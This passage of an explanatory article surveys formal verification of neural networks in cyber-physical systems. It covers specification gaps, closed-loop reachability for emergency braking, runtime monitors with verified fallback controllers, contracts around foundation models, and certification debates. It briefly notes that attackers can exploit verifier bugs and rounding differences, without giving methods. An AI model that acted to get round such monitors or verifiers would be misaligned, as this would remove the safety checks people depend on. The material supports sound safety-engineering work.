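Cordeiro and colleagues call the next problem the embedding gap. People state requirements in terms such as metres or yes and no, while a network takes lists of numbers as input. If an engineer encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the verifier usually checks the whole interval from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. The malware study also includes such values when it changes a yes-or-no feature by 0.1%.

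A wrong conversion can do more damage. Suppose a network receives distances as z = (d − 50)/20, where d is in metres, and must brake when d is below 10. The verifier then has to check every z below −2. If a colleague later changes the 20 to 25 and retrains the network, z = −2 means 0 metres. A new proof for z below −2 would be valid but would cover only negative distances, which never occur.

Vehicle addresses this by making the conversion part of the specification, which works when a programmer wrote the conversion. With a camera, the lens and sensor turn "a pedestrian ten metres ahead" into pixel values, so there is no code to include. Better specification languages therefore help more with networks like ACAS Xu or the Collins estimator than with perception networks.

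The running code can behave differently from the verified network, which the paper calls the implementation gap. One cause is rounded weights, and another is the order in which the computer adds numbers, which matters because it rounds after each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The standard file format for networks does not fix that order, and parallel processors can vary it from run to run. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs for which the running network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the idealised one.

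In most networks these errors are tiny, and a property that holds with a wide margin will probably still hold despite them. But an attacker can look for the exceptions, and can also target bugs in the verifier. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier programs for certifying a network's outputs as robust were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement and proved the program itself correct.

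Cordeiro and colleagues' ideal is a single language for training, specification and proof. In the short term, they consider it more realistic to keep the existing tools and formally define what each one must pass to the next. Even the ideal language, they concede, would only move the work of bridging the embedding gap into the conversion functions, and no language can provide the missing definition of a pedestrian.

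### Letting software write the specification

If people can't write the specifications, software may be able to infer them from data. In *AutoSpec*, which is independent of Johnson's work, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) train a decision tree on labelled examples. Each branch of the tree ends in a box of inputs with mostly similar labels, and the box becomes a rule that the output for any input inside it must be a particular class or lie in a particular range. The researchers then check the rules against examples they had held back.

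| Task | Inputs | Source of the rules | Held-back cases covered | Covered cases that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network throughput | 4 | human experts | 41% | 10% |
| Network throughput | 4 | AutoSpec | over 99.9% | 28% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | AutoSpec | 100% | 0.04% |
| Radio beam selection | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 100% | 57% |

Jin and colleagues combine coverage and correctness into one score. On the throughput task, AutoSpec scores 84 and the experts score 54. The gain comes entirely from coverage, since the generated rules are wrong more often than the human ones. A rule that real data contradict in 28% of cases can't serve as a safety requirement. With 4,096 inputs, the number of pixels in the malware pictures, the generated rules are wrong more than half the time.

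The method attaches a statistical guarantee to each rule, and all the beam-selection rules passed the check. The guarantee is weak for rules whose boxes contain few cases, because it divides the number of cases that fall into a box and break its rule by the number of cases in the whole dataset. If a box contains 0.1% of the data, its rule counts as 99.9% accurate even when every case in the box breaks it.

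Learned rules are more useful for finding bugs. In the throughput task, they exposed a network that predicted a sharp drop after four rising measurements. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false rules. If the network and the rules are learned from the same data, as in that experiment, both can contain the same mistake, and the network will then pass verification despite it.

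Language models can draw on other sources, such as regulations, manuals and accident reports. Zheng and colleagues suggest having a model propose a specification, checking it with independent tools, and returning any errors to the model for another attempt. This makes sense because the check doesn't rely on the model being right. One system they describe, TARGET, translates traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and turns it into simulated driving tests. Those rules govern what a car does, but they don't specify what its camera network should output for a given image.

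The checks also have a limit. Zheng and colleagues note that a well-formed formula can still misrepresent the requirement or leave out an important exception. They use "maintain a safe distance" as an example of a phrase that needs context to become precise. Suppose a model translates it as the two-second rule, d ≥ 2v, where d is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. The formula is consistent, and a controller can satisfy it. At a standstill, though, v is 0, so the formula allows the cars to touch. A theorem prover would not detect this error, because its input doesn't include the requirement that stopped cars need space between them. A person reviewing the formula might notice the error, or a simulation of stop-and-go traffic might reveal it.

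## From a verified network to a safe and certified system

A network is only one part of a machine, so the machine can still be unsafe even after a well-specified proof about the network. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask engineers to connect verified properties to the requirements of the whole system. They cite Johnson's 2025 Allerton presentation for this point, but the wording comes from all 14 authors.

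The following illustration ignores reaction time. A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². To stop, it needs

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

A neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking at 5 m/s² when the estimate falls to 45 m. Suppose the network always overestimates the distance by 10 m, but small changes to an image barely change its estimate. A verifier could then prove the network robust. But when the estimate is 45 m, the obstacle is only 35 m away, and the car hits it at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35) = √50, or about 7 m/s.

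Robustness keeps the estimates for similar images close to each other, but the car needs estimates close to the true distance. Engineers can write this requirement as a contract, which states what a component guarantees under given assumptions. For example, a contract could guarantee that the estimate is within 4 m of the true distance if the lens is clean. Then, when the estimate reaches 45 m, the obstacle is at least 41 m away, and the car stops with at least 1 m to spare.

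The brakes need a contract too. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. If it starts braking 41 m away, it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s, even though the network has satisfied its contract. Someone therefore has to check that each component's assumptions hold, whether they concern another component or the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues point out that, with this division, a team that retrains the network has to establish the 4 m bound again but doesn't have to repeat the analysis of the brakes.

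### Why a camera contract is hard to prove

To prove the 4 m bound, a verifier would need a description of every image that the camera could take at each distance. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, express the problem as a formula for the system's next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e)))).

Here x is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and e is its surroundings, such as light and road surface. The function s turns both into an image, the network h turns the image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and f gives the vehicle's response. Engineers can write down or inspect f, g and h, but they don't know s precisely. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything about s.

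Instead, they start from how much error the vehicle can tolerate. They fit a simple function that relates the network's estimates to the true values, and compute the largest range around it that keeps the vehicle safe. A program-analysis tool then checks the controller against every estimate in that range. They also run the real network on simulated images and measure how often its estimates fall within the range. They tried this on a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows rows of corn. The estimates fell within the range more than 90% of the time under some conditions, but agreement was poor in other parts of the state space. The proof therefore covers a vehicle with a simplified camera system, and the evidence that it applies to the real vehicle is only statistical.

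Such statistics also don't show whether errors come one at a time or in runs. If each image has a 0.1% chance of breaking the 4 m bound and the camera takes 15 images a second, the bound fails about once every 67 seconds on average. One bad estimate may do little harm because the car barely moves between images, but a low sun that spoils every image for several seconds is far more dangerous.

### Verifying the controller and the car together

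If the network receives measurements such as distance and speed, a verifier can analyse it together with a model of the physical system. This is closed-loop verification:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as distances of 97 to 97.5 m and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s.
2. Compute the set of commands that the network can give in those states.
3. Use the physical model to compute every state that can follow one control period later.
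4. Check these states against the unsafe ones. If there is no overlap, return to step 2 with the new set, until the chosen number of periods is complete.

Over-approximation is more troublesome here because the error from each period carries over to the next. Suppose a car's speed lies between 9 and 11 m/s, and its controller commands a deceleration in m/s² equal to the speed in m/s. With a period of 0.1 s, every possible speed falls by 10% per period, so after ten periods the width of the range has shrunk from 2 to 0.7 m/s. A method that doesn't track which command belongs to which speed must also combine the highest speed with the weakest braking, so the width of its range grows to 5.2 m/s. Star sets avoid this because the states and commands share the same weights.

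In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019), Tran, Cai and four colleagues, including Johnson as fifth author, applied the method to emergency braking. They used a driving simulator to train a controller with 80 hidden neurons to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Intervals and ordinary polyhedra became too loose after two control periods, while star sets stayed tight for 50. The exact calculation for those 50 periods took 831 seconds, and the over-approximate one took 104 and gave almost the same result.

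The researchers then searched for the highest starting speed they could prove safe at each distance. It rose with distance, from 4 m/s at 10 to 20 m to 10 m/s at 40 to 50 m and 26 m/s at 90 to 100 m. An engineer can use a table of these speeds directly, but only with three limits in mind.

**The verification covers only a few seconds.** The table covers 50 periods, or 3.3 seconds, and a separate proof for one set of starting states covers 4 seconds. In one simulation, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop, 1.88 m short of the other vehicle. The verified property requires that, at every step, full braking could still prevent a crash. But the learned controller may not brake fully after the last verified step, so the verification doesn't rule out a later crash.

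The study assumes that full braking stops the car from 25 m/s in 2 seconds, a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², which is more than most road cars can manage. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² would need 39 m to stop instead of 25 m, so the safety test is too lenient for it.

**Idealised sensing.** The proof assumes that the controller receives the exact distance and speed. If an estimator overstated the distance by 10 m, the results in the table would no longer hold, even though the proof would be unchanged.

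More recent results come from the competition category that Johnson co-founded. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) covers the performance of four tools on 12 benchmarks. NNV was not one of the four tools. The table shows selected results for three of them.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 0.5 s |
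| Quadrotor altitude | 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 58 min | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 14 min |
| Aeroplane | 2 s | refuted in 7 s | refuted in 6 s | refuted in 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The cruise-control times are a large improvement. In the 2019 study, NNV took about 51 minutes in total for the same scenario and a controller of the same size, though on a different computer. But the 2026 results are essentially the same as those of 2025, and no network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons. Network size isn't the only obstacle. In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance from the other spacecraft. Simulations suggest that the controller stays within this limit, but no tool has proved it for the full set of starting states.

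Another benchmark shows how much the safety result depends on the rest of the system. Its networks tell a pilot when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration. If the pilot always chooses the worst one, a near-collision is possible with the same networks.

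In the other, a controller balances a pendulum. Three tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that it met its requirement. The fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates and found that the controller failed.

### Checking safety during operation

In his February 2024 slides, Johnson reports several orders of magnitude of progress in analysing networks before deployment, but still calls monitoring during operation "essential". Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and restricting or replacing its learned controller when safety can no longer be shown. One common design, the Simplex architecture, has a learned controller for normal use, a monitor, and a simpler, verified fallback controller.

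In Johnson's approach, the monitor observes the machine and computes which states the machine could reach in the near future. This calculation leaves out the network, so the number of neurons doesn't matter. Because it has to finish before the next decision is due, Johnson and his colleagues use intervals and an algorithm that can stop at its deadline with a usable answer.

Suppose the car from the braking example makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and its learned controller can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². By the next decision, the car could have moved 2.0 m and reached 20.3 m/s, and it would then need another 41.2 m to stop. The monitor can leave the learned controller in control only if the obstacle is at least 43.3 m away. Otherwise, the fallback brakes fully.

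If the distance reading can be wrong by 4 m, the monitor needs a reading of at least 47.3 m. But with the estimator that reads 10 m too far, the obstacle is less than 37.3 m away when the fallback takes over, and the car hits it at more than 5 m/s. With the monitor, safety no longer depends on the learned controller's decisions, but it still depends on the accuracy of the measurements.

Johnson's demonstration with a simulated underwater vehicle includes such an assumption, allowing for errors of 0.025% in position, speed and heading. If the percentage applies to each coordinate, the allowed position error is only 2.5 cm at 100 m from the origin. Underwater vehicles can't receive GPS signals while submerged, so assuming such a small error for a real one would require strong evidence.

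The fallback also has to suit the machine. A car can brake and a drone may be able to hover, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Zheng and colleagues suggest using tests to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a switch, and acknowledge that this does not give a formal guarantee. Too cautious a threshold makes the car brake unnecessarily, but relaxing it too far may leave the fallback too little room to act.

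### Contracts around foundation models

Zheng and colleagues extend this approach to systems that contain foundation models. These models are too large and their tasks too open-ended for a complete proof, so the researchers propose verifying the contracts and interfaces around the models first. A model may interpret a scene or propose a plan, but it should not control the machine directly.

The central interface is a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their positions and their relations. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the perception component should output the evidence, the position, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the result is reliable. It should also be able to output "unknown". A planner can then use this record, and a verifier can check whether the planner follows a rule such as keeping a certain distance from every pedestrian.

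The conversion into symbols can discard information the planner needs. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a shape is a pedestrian, and the interface keeps only objects with a chance above 50%. The planner then treats the road as empty. A proof that its route avoids every recorded pedestrian would be valid, but the route could still hit this one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that later reasoning may be correct about a world model that is itself inaccurate. They want verifiers to check that conversions preserve uncertainty and positions, and testers to examine how the model connects to physical reality where no proof is possible.

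They propose to begin with tasks whose results a program can check, such as translating code or verifying small guardrail components. Researchers would then work on combining contracts across whole systems, and after that on building certifiable systems with monitors and fallbacks. More ambitious proofs about foundation models themselves would come last. This order is sensible because current verifiers are limited in scale. But the paper is a research agenda and doesn't test a complete system built this way, so it remains unclear whether the contracts can be strong enough to ensure safety and still weak enough for a real perception model to meet.

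### Does verification only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, is more sceptical. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that many papers substantially over-claim, though he supports verification as one method among several. He doesn't name Johnson, and some of his arguments apply to Johnson's position more than others.

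Hatfield-Dodds first argues that model weights are intractable to reason about, even in a "very small" model of a few billion parameters. This doesn't contradict Johnson. His tools work on far smaller networks, and he and his co-authors advise against starting with foundation models. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that treating a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. This is the implementation gap again, but "irrelevant" is too strong for properties that hold by a wide margin.

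His second argument, the most relevant to Johnson's work, is that a proof about a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. One of his examples is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans. Such a proof would require knowledge of biology that nobody has.

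The emergency-braking study depends on a model too, but braking is much better understood than the effects of arbitrary DNA. Moving the problem can also make it easier. The braking analysis reduces the question of whether the car is safe to whether the distance error stays within 4 m and the brakes achieve 5 m/s², both of which a test team can measure. Threat modelling would probably identify distance errors as a danger, but it wouldn't by itself show how large an error the car can tolerate. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still holds for a camera in open traffic, because no finite set of tests can show that the error stays within the bound in every scene.

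His third argument is that building formally verified software with AI can't replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Johnson doesn't propose such a replacement, so this objection hardly applies to him.

The charge of over-claiming does fit one of Johnson's joint papers, a 2019 braking study. In its abstract, Tran and colleagues say they determined the entire region of starting conditions in which safety is guaranteed. The supporting table covers 3.3 seconds, and the search stopped where the over-approximation could no longer prove safety, though the car may still be safe beyond that point.

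### What proofs can contribute to certification

Cars, aircraft and medical devices have software safety standards, but these predate the wide use of machine learning. In ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for a single weight in a neural network. Johnson wrote in his February 2024 slides that "No one fully knows what to do for machine learning components yet". He based this on continuing contact with companies such as Boeing and Toyota and with regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the same slides, he described a proof as evidence for a certification authority or regulator, typically in a form that a machine can check.

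The slides point to a 2020 report on design assurance for neural networks from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and to SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, a joint group of two standards organisations that works on AI in aviation. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu, an engineer at the aerospace company Collins, writes that existing standards are often insufficient or inapplicable, that certification authorities have released guidance, and that formal verification is a promising means of compliance. This is a weaker claim than saying it is an accepted means, and in October 2026 Zheng and colleagues still listed how to map formal results to safety standards as a subject for research.

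A regulator also needs to know which inputs a proof should cover. Engineers commonly take the lowest and highest training value of each input and verify the network for every combination of values in those ranges. Some of these combinations are impossible because aircraft measurements depend on one another. Air pressure falls with altitude, for example, so sea-level pressure can't occur at 10,000 m. Liu notes that counterexamples outside the operating conditions are irrelevant to certification, and proposes using the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains it. The hull excludes many impossible combinations, but it can also exclude real conditions that are missing from the data, so the applicant still has to show that the data are representative.

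Johnson expects trust in a system to depend on more than proofs. In Johnson and Steffen's interview, he treats trust mainly as a question of whether designers can rely on the system to do what they intended. He compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. People trust buildings because licensed engineers use established methods, and because standards and building codes set criteria for construction. Johnson is a licensed professional engineer but says he doesn't work on regulation or policy. He also acknowledges that AI designers don't fully understand how their systems operate, and says of self-driving cars that "we're not there yet".

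The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks misses one dangerous fault in 100. If the misses are independent, only one fault in a million passes all three. But if the controller, the monitor and the tests all rely on the same biased distance estimate, a single fault can pass every check. A certification authority would therefore need to know how strong each piece of evidence is and what the pieces have in common.

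Some of that evidence also goes out of date. Zheng and colleagues argue that a certificate based on a single assessment before deployment suits these systems poorly, because their models and surroundings change. They propose continuous assurance cases, which link each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Engineers update these cases while the system is in operation. For the braking car, they would need to recheck only the 4 m bound after fitting a new camera, and only the braking analysis if the tyres wore down.

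This is a good reason to record contracts explicitly, but monitoring must be able to detect a broken assumption. A car with only one distance sensor can't tell from that sensor alone that it always reads 10 m too far. The car needs a second measurement, such as one from radar, whose errors have different causes.
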